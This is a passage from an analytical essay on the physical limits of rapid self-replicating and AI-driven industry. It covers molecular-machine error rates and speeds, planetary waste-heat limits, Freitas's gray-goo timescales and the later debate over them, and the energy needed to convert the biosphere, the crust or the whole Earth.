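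Drexler's answer was to make the machines very stiff. The typical sideways movement of an arm's tip is

x = √(kT ÷ s)

where s is the stiffness, the force needed to push the tip a given distance. At room temperature, a soft arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon bond. At 10 newtons per metre, the movement falls to 0.02 nanometres.

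Suppose a placement fails whenever the tip is more than half a bond length off to either side. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would then miss about once in 7,000 placements, and an arm with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre about once in 450 million. Shaking is no fundamental barrier if the whole arm, including the molecule at its tip, can be that stiff. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) restated the case and cited computer models of stiff structures as support.

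The new experiments test only part of this answer. Thermal movement at 4 K is about one-ninth of its size at room temperature, though at 77 K it is about half. Cowie and colleagues found that in nine of their 351 attempts, the tool had pulled a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of delivering its carbon. They list sideways flexing of the tool as one possible cause.

Jones also warned that atoms at the surface of a small part may rearrange, changing the part's shape from the one designed. Blue and colleagues saw surface atoms rearrange on bare silicon. After they removed two neighbouring atoms, some of the remaining ones shifted and formed a new pair, even at 4 K. A hydrogen coating helps because it leaves fewer atoms free to form new bonds, but any machine that builds on such a surface has to remove some of the hydrogen first.

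In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the blogger bhauth argues that microscopic machines could not make the highly reactive molecules needed to add carbon to diamond, because making them takes extreme conditions and large containers. Enzymes would not help, bhauth argues, because they cannot hold these molecules stable for long enough. bhauth also doubts that a tiny machine could keep a vacuum inside itself while taking in material from outside.

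Drexler's machines would not use enzymes, and the Ottawa team made a reactive carbon pair simply by knocking off an iodine atom. But the team worked inside a large vacuum chamber, with tools that chemists had made in advance. bhauth's objection is therefore much stronger against free-living replicators, such as Yudkowsky's imagined bacteria, than against a factory, which could sit inside one large chamber and receive prepared chemicals from outside. The factory would then depend on the industry that supplied those chemicals.

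### How far the evidence goes

The US National Research Council reviewed the dispute in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It found that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and energy efficiency they would actually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments. Two decades later, experiments have partly settled the question of error rates for a few reactions, but have hardly begun to settle the question of speed.

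Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. He said that routinely picking up and dropping an atom was much harder than sliding it across a surface. The Ottawa team can now routinely deliver pairs of carbon atoms, though a four-atom chain is still far simpler than a gear or an arm.

In the comments on titotal's article, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave about an 80% chance that a self-copying diamond-based factory is possible at all. titotal gave no more than 10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the design. Their estimates were much closer for machines that could use any material. Kokotajlo gave a 95% chance that a general-purpose replicator dramatically more impressive than ordinary life is possible. titotal gave more than a 95% chance that something more impressive than bacteria is possible,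 but had no idea how much more impressive it could be.

The choice of material also affects the speed. Another commenter pointed out that stiffness would let diamond machines place atoms predictably. Softer machines would rely more on random motion, and their steps would sometimes fail, so they would need many repair and recycling systems, as cells do. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that he now prefers to say "covalently bonded" bacteria (held together by strong chemical bonds), because "diamondoid" draws attention to the lack of a known way to build diamond. That makes his replicators easier to defend as a possibility, but Drexler's calculations for stiff arms no longer show how fast they could copy themselves.

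### A million placements a second

Drexler's arm would make as many placements as all 351 of Cowie and colleagues' attempts in about a third of a millisecond. Their procedure is slow because they take a new image after every step towards the tool, and a scanning tunnelling microscope usually needs a minute or more for an image. They report yields but not speeds, so the gap has to be estimated:

| Time for one transfer | How many times faster Drexler's arm would be |
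|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 million |
| 10 minutes | 600 million |
| 1 hour | 3.6 billion |

Ten minutes to an hour is a reasonable guess for the present method, so the gap is probably a factor of several hundred million to a few billion. Comparing only speeds of movement gives a similar figure. titotal mentions "nanocars", molecules with four buckyball wheels, which electric fields or electrons from a probe tip can drive at up to 300 nanometres an hour. The tip of Drexler's arm would move 120 million times as fast.

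Drexler's arm has a much smaller advantage over biological machines. A ribosome follows instructions and places 20 amino acids a second, so the arm would be 50,000 times as fast. But each amino acid contains 10 to 25 atoms, so if the arm places single atoms, its advantage falls to between 2,000 and 5,000 times.

The microscope's slowness is weak evidence about what physics allows. The microscope is large and takes an image to check every result, which a factory repeating a familiar step would not need to do. Drexler's geometry implies that much of the speed would come from making the machine smaller. But nobody has built a small arm that can place atoms, so the rate of a million placements a second is still only a calculation, and it doesn't include the time needed to invent the arm.

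Machines made of DNA have gone further in copying themselves. In 2017, a team led by Paul Chaikin and Nadrian Seeman at New York University copied small rafts of folded DNA. Each raft lined up loose DNA tiles in its own pattern, ultraviolet light bonded the tiles together, and heat separated the copy from the original. The number of rafts nearly doubled each cycle and passed 7 million after 24. In 2023, the same laboratory reported a DNA robot about 100 nanometres in size that could position and fold supplied parts into a copy of itself.

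These systems show that artificial molecular machines can multiply exponentially, but their closure is very low because people made the DNA parts and controlled the light and temperature. In this respect the systems resemble the Cornell robots that stacked ready-made cubes into copies of themselves. The replicators in Drexler's and Freitas's calculations would instead have to make every part from small molecules.

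### Stronger bonds and faster copying

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that engineers could surpass cells because evolution mostly improves organisms through small changes, each of which has to be useful on its own. Proteins suit this process because weak forces, which the two compare to static cling, hold their folded shapes together. A small mutation can then produce a slightly different protein that still works. An engineer who could plan many changes at once could use much stronger bonds.

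Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998. It is a diamond or sapphire sphere about a micrometre across that holds gas at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might not work, but they expect that some design could greatly outperform the natural cell.

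bhauth replies that they confuse the strength of a bond with the strength of a material. Real materials fail where cracks spread, and diamond cracks easily. Spider silk, which is made of protein, can be stronger than steel of the same thickness. bhauth also thinks that animals have bones of calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them, which is not true of diamond. On this view, evolution did not overlook diamond bones for lack of foresight. A commenter answered that precise control of a material's fine structure could prevent cracks, so that the strength of the bonds would become the limit after all.

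Stronger materials would matter for a weapon or an aircraft, but they do not by themselves make copying faster. Weak bonds let an enzyme change shape, grip a molecule and release it again. Strong bonds would make a machine stiffer and so more accurate, but also harder to take apart when something went wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares also note that aircraft can carry cargo 10,000 times as heavy as birds can. This is good evidence that engineering can beat biology at a particular task, but poor evidence about replication, because a bird can produce another bird from seeds and insects, while building an aircraft takes a whole industry. The case for faster replication depends on the speed and accuracy of the arms, which nobody has tested yet.

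### The energy limit still applies

Replicators with fast arms would still need energy. Suppose a film of solar-powered replicators has the density of diamond, takes 100 MJ per kilogram to make, and turns sunlight into an average of 40 watts per square metre, the same as Binder's solar film. The film's thickness then determines how quickly it can collect the energy for a copy.

| Thickness | Time to collect the energy for a copy | Shortest doubling time |
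|---|---|---|
| 0.1 micrometres | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 micrometre | 2.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10 micrometres | 1 day | 17 hours |
| 100 micrometres | 10 days | 7 days |

The collection times for the two thinnest films are close to Freitas's limits of about 1,000 and 10,000 seconds for airborne replicators of the same sizes. The time for the thinnest film is too short, since much of the light would pass through it. A film could copy itself in 100 seconds on average sunlight only if it were no more than about 11 nanometres thick, but Freitas's assembler would be about 80 nanometres across even if it were solid diamond. Such a machine could reach its full speed only with a concentrated source of energy, as bacteria do in broth.

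Binder similarly argues that if an economy built on nanotechnology had to store power overnight and send it across a country, it would still need batteries and cables, with the same physical limits as ordinary ones. He therefore expects such an economy to double in weeks, like his solar design.

He leaves open the possibility that machines could double in several days, but only if they work where they collect their energy. If building it took 100 MJ/kg, a film as heavy as his panel, about 100 grams per square metre, would need 2.9 days to collect the energy for a copy. It could double in two days at best, if it used all its energy to copy itself. Thinner machines could double faster, but they would have to make something more useful than more film.

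## How much power the Earth can carry

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whether in steelworks or molecular arms. The Earth is surrounded by vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating it to space as infrared light. An industry that kept doubling its power use would therefore warm the planet even if it burned no fossil fuels.

### The heat balance

About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the globe and over day and night. Clouds, ice and pale ground reflect 30% of it, and the Earth absorbs the other 238 watts. That comes to 120,000 terawatts (TW) over the whole planet. People use about 20 TW, or 0.04 watts per square metre.

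The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvin above absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator. If extra heat enters, the Earth warms until it radiates that much more.

A small rise in temperature increases T⁴ by four times the same fraction, so each extra degree requires additional power of 4 × P ÷ T. Freitas simplifies the Earth to a nearly black ball without greenhouse gases that absorbs all 1.75×10¹⁷ W of the sunlight falling on it. Its average temperature is then 281 K, or 8 °C, and each extra degree needs

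4 × 1.75×10¹⁷ ÷ 281 ≈ 2.5×10¹⁵ W

Ten doublings of today's 20 TW give 20,480 TW, or 2.05×10¹⁶ W. Dividing by 2.5×10¹⁵ gives a warming of about 8 °C.

The real Earth would warm more, because greenhouse gases send some of the escaping heat back down. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, include this effect in a simple formula. For an added heat of Q watts per square metre and a present average temperature of 288 K, the warming is

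ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1]

Each degree then needs about 1.7×10¹⁵ W, and ten doublings add 11 °C.

This formula still leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. If waste heat acts the same way, it takes only about 0.67×10¹⁵ W of it to warm the planet by one degree.

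| Doublings from 20 TW | Power | No greenhouse effect | Greenhouse effect | With feedbacks | Time at yearly doublings | Time at two-week doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 TW | 0.3 °C | 0.4 °C | 1 °C | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 1 °C | 1.5 °C | 4 °C | 7 years | 14 weeks |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 2 °C | 3 °C | 8 °C | 8 years | 16 weeks |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 8 °C | 11 °C | 30 °C | 10 years | 20 weeks |

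The warming figures are for a planet that has had time to adjust to the new heat. The 30 °C figure is the least reliable, because it extrapolates from an estimate for a few degrees of warming to climates far beyond those scientists have studied. But the choice of model changes the number of doublings only slightly. In a model without any greenhouse effect, a warming of 4 °C would take nine doublings instead of seven.

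### How long the oceans would delay the warming

Freitas puts the heat capacity of the oceans at about 6×10²⁴ joules per degree, so 20,480 TW would take about nine years to warm all their water by one degree. But the deep ocean takes centuries to mix with the surface. The top 100 metres, which mix much faster, have a heat capacity of only about 1.5×10²³ joules per degree.

Some of the added heat warms this water and the rest escapes to space. If power grows at a rate g, the warming soon grows at the same rate, and

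ΔT = P ÷ (k + g × C)

where k is the extra power radiated per degree and C is the heat capacity of the water. With feedbacks included, ten yearly doublings would have warmed the surface water by about 5 °C at the moment they ended. Ten two-week doublings would have warmed it by only 0.24 °C, because nearly all the heat would still be in the water.

That delay would be short. After five more two-week doublings, 30 weeks from the start, the surface water would be 8 °C warmer. By then the machines would release more than five times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. With yearly doublings, the water would warm by 8 °C in about ten and a half years. The upper ocean delays this much warming by about 14 weeks in the fast case and two and a half years in the slow one, compared with a planet whose temperature adjusts at once.

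Land would get less protection. By Freitas's figures, the atmosphere absorbs about 5×10²¹ joules for each degree it warms, so 20,480 TW would warm it by a degree in about three days if the heat stayed in the air. Winds would carry much of that heat out to sea, but places crowded with machines would be far hotter than the global average.

### New heat and borrowed sunlight

Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all add new heat to the Earth, because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A nuclear power station typically produces about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, counting the electricity itself, which turns into heat when used. Burning fossil fuels also adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, which currently causes far more warming than the waste heat does. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that human greenhouse gases trap 2.7 watts per square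 metre, almost 70 times today's waste heat.

Solar panels add little extra heat to the Earth, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. The electricity they generate turns into heat somewhere else. Wind turbines and dams also add little, since they only redirect energy that sunlight has already supplied.

But solar panels are darker than most ground, so they absorb light that would have gone back to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat as

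Q = P × (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

where P is the power the panels absorb, a is the share of light that the Earth reflected before and b is the share that the panels reflect. If a is 30% and b is 10%, the extra heat is 22% of P. They call this a lower bound, because real panels turn only part of the light they absorb into electricity.

The amount of heat Binder's plastic film adds depends on the ground it covers. A sunny site gets an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, from which the film generates 40 watts of electricity. If the film reflects 10% of the light, then on pale desert that reflected 35%, it would absorb an extra 50 watts per square metre, or 1.25 watts of new heat for each watt of electricity. On dark soil that reflected 15%, it would absorb an extra 10 watts, or 0.25 watts of new heat for each watt of electricity.

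Solar panels would cause less heating if they reflected the infrared light they cannot use, so their darkness is largely an engineering limit. Balbi and Lingam cite some studies in which existing solar farms warmed their surroundings and others in which the farms cooled them.

### The ceiling for solar power

Covering all land with Binder's film would supply about 6,000 TW. That is 300 times present energy use, or slightly more than eight doublings. Industry would reach this ceiling in about eight years if it doubled every year, and in less than four months if it doubled every two weeks.

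Even 6,000 TW is too high, because not all land is as sunny as a good site. Covering all land with solar film would also leave none for farms or forests. If ordinary land reflects about 25% of the light, the darker film would add roughly 4,500 TW of new heat, enough for about 7 °C of warming with feedbacks. Clouds would have stopped some of the reflected light from escaping anyway, so the actual heating would be somewhat lower.

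Covering the oceans as well would raise the supply to about 20,000 TW, less than two more doublings. Using cells at the theoretical limit of 46% efficiency would add less than one doubling. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the upper limit at all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, about 174,000 TW. That limit is only 13 doublings away, though no real system could reach it, because it would have to capture and convert all of that sunlight without loss.

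Once solar panels cover the available area, industry can grow only by using energy more efficiently, finding a source other than sunlight, or leaving the Earth.

### Freitas's limit for microscopic replicators

Freitas applied the same heat balance to replicators that consume the biosphere. He considered the last replication cycle, in which the machines double for the final time, because that cycle releases the most heat. The least time it can take without the Earth's average temperature rising above T is

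t = E ÷ (2.8×10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75×10¹⁷)

E is the heat released during the last cycle. The first term in the denominator is the total power the Earth radiates at temperature T, and the second is the power it receives from the Sun. Their difference is the rate at which the planet can shed waste heat.

Freitas calculated E by multiplying the dissipation per kilogram by the mass of all living things, 5×10¹⁵ kg. With Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ/kg, E is 5×10²³ joules. At 285 K, 4 °C above the starting temperature in his model, the Earth can shed 9.7×10¹⁵ W of waste heat. At that rate, the last cycle takes 5.1×10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

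The next table converts Freitas's results for the last cycle into everyday units.

| Average temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 20 months |
| 27 °C | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 47 °C | 1 hour | 11 hours | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| 100 °C | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 227 °C | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 3 days |

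The temperatures in the hottest rows would harm the machines as well as people. Above 100 °C, water boils, which would kill living things and prevent the machines from using chemistry that needs liquid water. Wood and paper can catch fire at around 227 °C, which would burn material the machines consume. Even diamond burns in air at roughly 600 to 800 °C.

### From exponential growth to a fixed rate

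Heat limits self-copying machines while their total mass is still small. In Freitas's model, an Earth with an average temperature of 27 °C can shed about 5.2×10¹⁶ W of waste heat. Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds, using 100 MJ per kilogram copied, release a million watts per kilogram, so no more than about 5×10¹⁰ kg of them can work at full speed at once. That is 0.001% of the mass of living things.

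From then on, the planet's temperature fixes the total rate of production. After each doubling, twice as many machines have to share the same heat allowance, so the next doubling takes twice as long. The last doubling takes about as long as all the earlier heat-limited ones together, so Freitas estimates that the heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last doubling.

Starting from a single machine, the first 95 doublings would take less than three hours, and the last 17 about seven months. Machines that copied themselves in one second would hit the limit earlier, at a hundredth of the total mass, but would not finish any sooner.

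The same rule changes the best-known result in Freitas's paper. His abstract gives 20 months for the whole conversion at 4 °C of warming, but his table gives 20 months for the last cycle alone. The whole conversion would take about 40 months under his rule.

### Checking the assumptions

Freitas seems to have overestimated the heat. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ/kg applies to each kilogram of finished machine, but the machines can contain only 23% of the biosphere's mass, and the last doubling makes half of that. That doubling would produce about 5.8×10¹⁴ kg of machines and release 5.8×10²² joules, about a ninth of the figure Freitas used. He also estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, so machines powered by biomass could not release five times as much in one cycle.

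With the smaller figure and the rest of his model unchanged, the last cycle takes about ten weeks at 4 °C of warming, and the whole conversion takes about four and a half months. If the machines let the average temperature rise to 27 °C, the whole conversion takes 26 days.

Leaving out the greenhouse effect has the opposite result. With feedbacks, 2.7×10¹⁵ W would be enough to warm the planet by 4 °C, well below the 9.7×10¹⁵ W that Freitas allowed. At the lower power, the whole conversion would take about 16 months. Freitas did note that greenhouse gases would amplify the heating.

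If the top 100 metres of the sea absorbed all the heat from the conversion, they would warm by less than 1 °C, so a conversion that took a few months might warm the planet less than in either calculation. Freitas accepted that the heat would barely matter if it spread evenly through land and sea, but he argued that it would stay near the machines. He estimated that 99.98% of living matter is on land, and motionless air conducts heat poorly. If all the heat from burning the biosphere stayed in the biomass and the machines, they would warm by about 5,000 °C.

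Hot ground makes the air above it rise and mix, an effect Freitas left to later work. With dissipation at 100 MJ/kg and a warming limit of 4 °C, the conversion time is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, but is likely to be months rather than hours.

### The argument over gray goo

Freitas wanted to know whether defenders would have time to detect the machines and respond. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list that May, Finney (2000) disputed the conclusions Freitas drew from his numbers. The 20-month estimate makes sense only if the machines limit their own growth to avoid notice. Finney called this absurd, since people would notice the loss of New York long before they noticed a warming of 4 °C.

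Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ/kg. Drexler had given it for designs in which low dissipation was not a priority, but it would be a priority for machines designed to hide their heat. Plants use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ/kg, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. With the smaller mass of machines calculated above, the time would fall to less than three days.

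He went further and wrote that everything would be over in minutes at Drexler's theoretical best of 0.1 MJ/kg. His source was Freitas's estimate of 76 seconds, which ignores heat and assumes a one-second replication time that Freitas considered out of reach.

Robert Bradbury's reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), came the next day. Bradbury, who had commented on the paper before its release, agreed that the machines could not stay hidden for 20 months and said the paper's purpose was to set limits. But he doubted that machines could be both efficient and fast. A process that wastes little energy has to run close to reversibly, and therefore slowly. Cells move most molecules by letting them drift, which is slow but produces little heat. Faster transport would produce more heat. Like Freitas, he doubted that early nanotechnology would be more efficient than biology.

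Nobody has a design that combines 0.1 MJ/kg with a replication time of 100 seconds, and Bradbury's argument against that combination is strong. It is weaker against 10 MJ/kg, which is still a hundred times the theoretical minimum. Plants grow using less than 100 MJ/kg, although they do so slowly. A superintelligence might well find a design somewhere in between, and each tenfold reduction in energy per kilogram would make the heat-limited phase ten times shorter.

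The two also disagreed about defence. Finney thought Freitas had made defence sound too easy, because in Freitas's scenario the defenders would inspect every complex cell on the planet while the attackers were less efficient than grass. Bradbury answered that destroying a delicate machine takes much less energy than building one, and that prepared defenders could deploy within days or weeks. He conceded that even 20 months might not help without preparation.

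### Forecasts of waste heat

Concern about waste heat is much older than the debate about AI. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that human heat production would rival the Sun's contribution in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. Growth has been slower since then. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, world energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, and at that rate it would take another four centuries to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

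Balbi and Lingam find that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. A tenfold error in the heat would shift that date by only 230 years. If energy use doubled every year, the same error would shift the date by about three years and four months.

Two papers from 2026 apply the argument to AI. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the "Kelvin limit". The time is

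t = ln(heat limit ÷ present energy use) ÷ g

In the model, the planet would reach its heat limit of 100 °C at about 22,000 times present energy use. If energy use grew at a continuous rate of 15% per year, doubling every 4.6 years, that would take about 67 years (ln 22,000 ≈ 10, and 10 / 0.15 ≈ 67).

The weak point is the growth rate, which Nachtrieb and Smith take from data centres and apply to all energy use, though data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If data centres alone grew at that rate from their current 0.05 TW or so, reaching the same limit would take about 40 years longer. But an industrial explosion would involve all of industry and would be much faster. At one doubling a year, total energy use would reach their limit in a little over 14 years.

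Their heat calculation slightly overestimates how long energy use could grow, because it starts from 255 K, the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases, instead of the actual 288 K. Starting from 288 K brings the limit forward by about five years. Boiling is also a very late limit to use, since at the same growth rate waste heat would warm the planet by 4 °C after about 33 years. Their simulation nevertheless lets energy use keep growing until fusion has used up the heavy hydrogen in the oceans, about 80 years after the surface would have reached 100 °C.

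*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that heat will be the main obstacle to AI's growth in the coming decades, but it does not estimate how much heat the planet can bear. Even with climate feedbacks, warming the Earth by 1 °C would take roughly 13,000 times the power that data centres use now. Their power use would reach that level in 63 years if it grew by 15% a year, or in 14 years if it doubled every year. The paper also calls solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects existing heat, but this overlooks that solar panels are dark and can absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

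### How much room is left

Researchers at Epoch AI accept that physical limits exist but think these limits are too distant to stop growth from accelerating. People use only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up area about a hundredfold.

Their figures imply a share nearer 0.1%, because they put total sunlight at only a quarter of its true value and energy use at about twice the usual figure. They seem to have multiplied the average sunlight per square metre of the Earth's surface by the area of the Earth's disc, which is a quarter of the surface area. This error makes their estimate of the available energy too low.

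Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30% a year or more. A hundredfold expansion would allow almost 18 years of growth at that rate, so their conclusion holds for the early stages. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Erdil described limits on land, energy and minerals as "many orders of magnitude away".

For waste heat, "many" is too strong. With feedbacks, a 34-fold increase in new heat is enough for 1 °C of warming, and a 130-fold increase for 4 °C. The Epoch argument gives good reason to think the heat limit would allow output to double a few times, but little reason to think machines could go on to rebuild the planet, because even a thousandfold increase is only about ten doublings. Better efficiency would let output grow more than energy use, though the minimum energy needed to make steel or aluminium limits how much more.

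### A hot planet, a shaded planet or space

A system that did not protect living things could let the Earth get much hotter, but this would allow few extra doublings of power use. The power the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so doubling the temperature in kelvin allows 16 times the power, or four doublings. In Freitas's model, an average temperature of 100 °C allows about 14 doublings from today's energy use, 227 °C allows 16 and 727 °C allows 20. At one doubling every two weeks, the six doublings between 100 °C and 727 °C would take only about three months.

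Water makes even this too optimistic. Planetary scientists calculate that an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, unless the surface is hotter than 1,000 °C. The Earth already has to radiate 238. After ten doublings, the new heat would bring the total to 278, and an eleventh would push it past the limit. The surface would then keep heating up as long as the machines kept running. If their power stayed constant, the oceans would take thousands of years to boil away, but air and land would become too hot for ordinary electronics much sooner.

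Machines that did not need sunlight, such as those powered by fusion, could cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight. Raising the reflected share from 30% to 42% would cancel the heat from ten doublings. Blocking all sunlight would allow 120,000 TW at today's average temperature, or between 12 and 13 doublings, but it would kill nearly all plants.

Far more power is available in space. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, and power use could double about 44 times from today before it reached that total output. A panel in constant sunlight near the Earth also receives almost seven times as much light as one at a sunny site on the ground. Companies have begun planning to use solar power in space on a small scale, and SpaceX applied in 2026 for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

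Getting rid of heat is no easier in orbit, however. Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is a good insulator, so machines there can cool themselves only by radiation. A flat radiator at 27 °C sheds about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Shedding 20,480 TW would take 22 million square kilometres of radiator, nearly the area of North America. At 327 °C, a sixteenth of that area would do, but the equipment would have to work at that temperature or use extra energy to pump its heat into the radiators.

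Computing is the easiest work to move off the Earth, because its results can return as radio signals that carry almost no heat. Power beamed down from orbit would add heat at the ground, just as fusion power would. A project to rebuild the Earth's surface would also have to release much of its heat there, even if its computers were in space.

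## The energy needed to convert a biosphere, a crust or a planet

The Earth's ability to shed heat limits how fast machines can work, but how long a project takes also depends on the total energy it needs. "Transforming the planet" could mean rebuilding its cities or taking it apart down to the core, which would take tens of billions of times more energy.

For any target, the shortest possible time is

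time = mass × energy per kilogram ÷ power

The table assumes that machines use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is 1.75×10¹⁷ W, or about 5.5×10²⁴ joules a year.

| Target | Mass | Energy per kilogram | Total energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the air's carbon into diamond | 9×10¹⁴ kg | 33 MJ | 3×10²² J | 2 days |
| Turning the sea's dissolved carbon into diamond | 3.8×10¹⁶ kg | 33 MJ | 1.3×10²⁴ J | 12 weeks |
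| Converting all living things | 5×10¹⁵ kg | 100 MJ | 5×10²³ J | 33 days |
| Converting the top kilometre of crust | 1.4×10²¹ kg | 10 MJ | 1.4×10²⁸ J | 2,500 years |
| Converting the whole crust | 2.8×10²² kg | 10 MJ | 2.8×10²⁹ J | 51,000 years |
| Taking the Earth apart | 6×10²⁴ kg | 42 MJ | 2.5×10³² J | 45 million years |

### Air and living things

Burning a kilogram of diamond to carbon dioxide releases about 33 MJ, so turning the gas back into diamond takes at least as much. In 2000, Freitas put the carbon in the air at 5.2×10¹⁴ kg, which would take 27 hours to convert. He seems to have treated carbon dioxide's share of the air's molecules as its share of the air's mass, which gives too low a figure because the gas is heavier than air. Its concentration has also risen since then. With both corrections, the air contains about 9×10¹⁴ kg of carbon:

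9×10¹⁴ kg × 33 MJ/kg ≈ 3×10²² J

Separating the carbon dioxide from the air would add at least 5% to the energy needed. The world's plants would need seven or eight years to take in as much carbon.

The figure for living things uses Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ/kg for molecular manufacturing, which already includes waste, and assumes that the whole mass of the biosphere is converted. If the machines were made mainly of carbon, they could use only 23% of that mass, and the conversion would take about eight days instead of 33.

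Living matter is also a source of fuel. Freitas estimates that a square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, with 10 MJ of recoverable energy per kilogram. That is about as much energy as the same area receives in ten days of sunshine. Burning the whole biosphere would use up only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

The biosphere's recoverable energy would run out before its carbon. Each kilogram of diamond machinery would store 33 MJ, and making it would release another 100 MJ as heat. At that rate, the biosphere's 5×10²² joules of recoverable energy would be enough to make about 3.8×10¹⁴ kg of machines, using a third of its carbon. Converting the rest would take sunlight or some other energy source.

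### Crust and planet

The Earth's surface covers 5.1×10¹⁴ square metres, and a cubic metre of rock weighs about 2,700 kg. The top kilometre therefore has a mass of

5.1×10¹⁴ m² × 1,000 m × 2,700 kg/m³ ≈ 1.4×10²¹ kg

Turning rock into useful materials takes roughly 10 MJ/kg on average. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that the thermodynamic minimum for most materials is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. Melting the rock alone, at about 1.8 MJ/kg, would take roughly 450 years.

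Taking the Earth apart means lifting all its matter away against its own gravity. The least energy that can do this is the gravitational binding energy. For a ball of uniform density, it is

U = 3 × G × M² ÷ (5 × R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and R is the radius. This gives 2.2×10³² joules for the Earth. The actual figure is about 2.5×10³² joules, because the dense core holds the planet together more tightly.

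Taking the planet apart needs only slightly more energy per kilogram than making diamond from carbon dioxide. It would take so long because the planet has over a billion times the mass of its living things.

### At lower efficiency

All these times assume that no sunlight goes to waste. The figures for diamond and for taking the Earth apart also assume that the work itself wastes no energy. If machines put only 10% of the sunlight to use, converting the top kilometre of crust would take

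1.4×10²⁸ J ÷ (0.1 × 5.5×10²⁴ J per year) ≈ 25,000 years

Even 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth is an optimistic figure for solar panels on the ground. Binder's plastic film would deliver 6,000 TW, or about 3.4%, if it covered all land. The 40 watts from each square metre of film could convert the rock below it to a depth of about five centimetres a year, however much land the film covers.

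Fusion could supply more power than sunlight. Fusing the heavy hydrogen in the oceans could release about 1.5×10³¹ joules, which is a thousand times the energy needed to convert the top kilometre of crust but only 6% of the Earth's gravitational binding energy.

### Why rock makes poor fuel

Machines that consumed living things would get both carbon and fuel from them. Rock contains little carbon, and machines could not burn it for fuel because most of its silicon, aluminium and iron has already combined with oxygen.

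Freitas also considered underground energy sources. Natural radioactivity in rock releases at most 2.6×10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, while current designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts for the same volume. One cubic metre of working machines would therefore need the power released by almost 400 cubic kilometres of rock. At the same rate, a kilogram of rock would take about seven billion years to release the 10 MJ needed to convert it, longer than the Earth has existed.

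Heat rising from the Earth's interior is also weak, at about 0.05 watts per square metre. Some underground bacteria live on iron minerals or the remains of ancient algae, but Freitas considered these energy sources highly limited. Any oil deep in the crust would be of little use without oxygen to burn it.

Carbon makes up only about 0.03% of crustal rock, so extracting a kilogram of it would require about three tonnes of rock. Machines made of sapphire, which consists of aluminium and oxygen, would avoid this shortage but would still lack energy. By Freitas's figures, machines could not consume their way through rock using only the energy they find there. Mines powered from the surface could still work, but only as fast as sunlight allows.

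### The Sun's whole output

The Sun emits 3.8×10²⁶ W. All of it together would supply the Earth's binding energy in

2.5×10³² J ÷ 3.8×10²⁶ W ≈ 660,000 seconds

or just over a week. But somebody would first have to surround the Sun with collectors.

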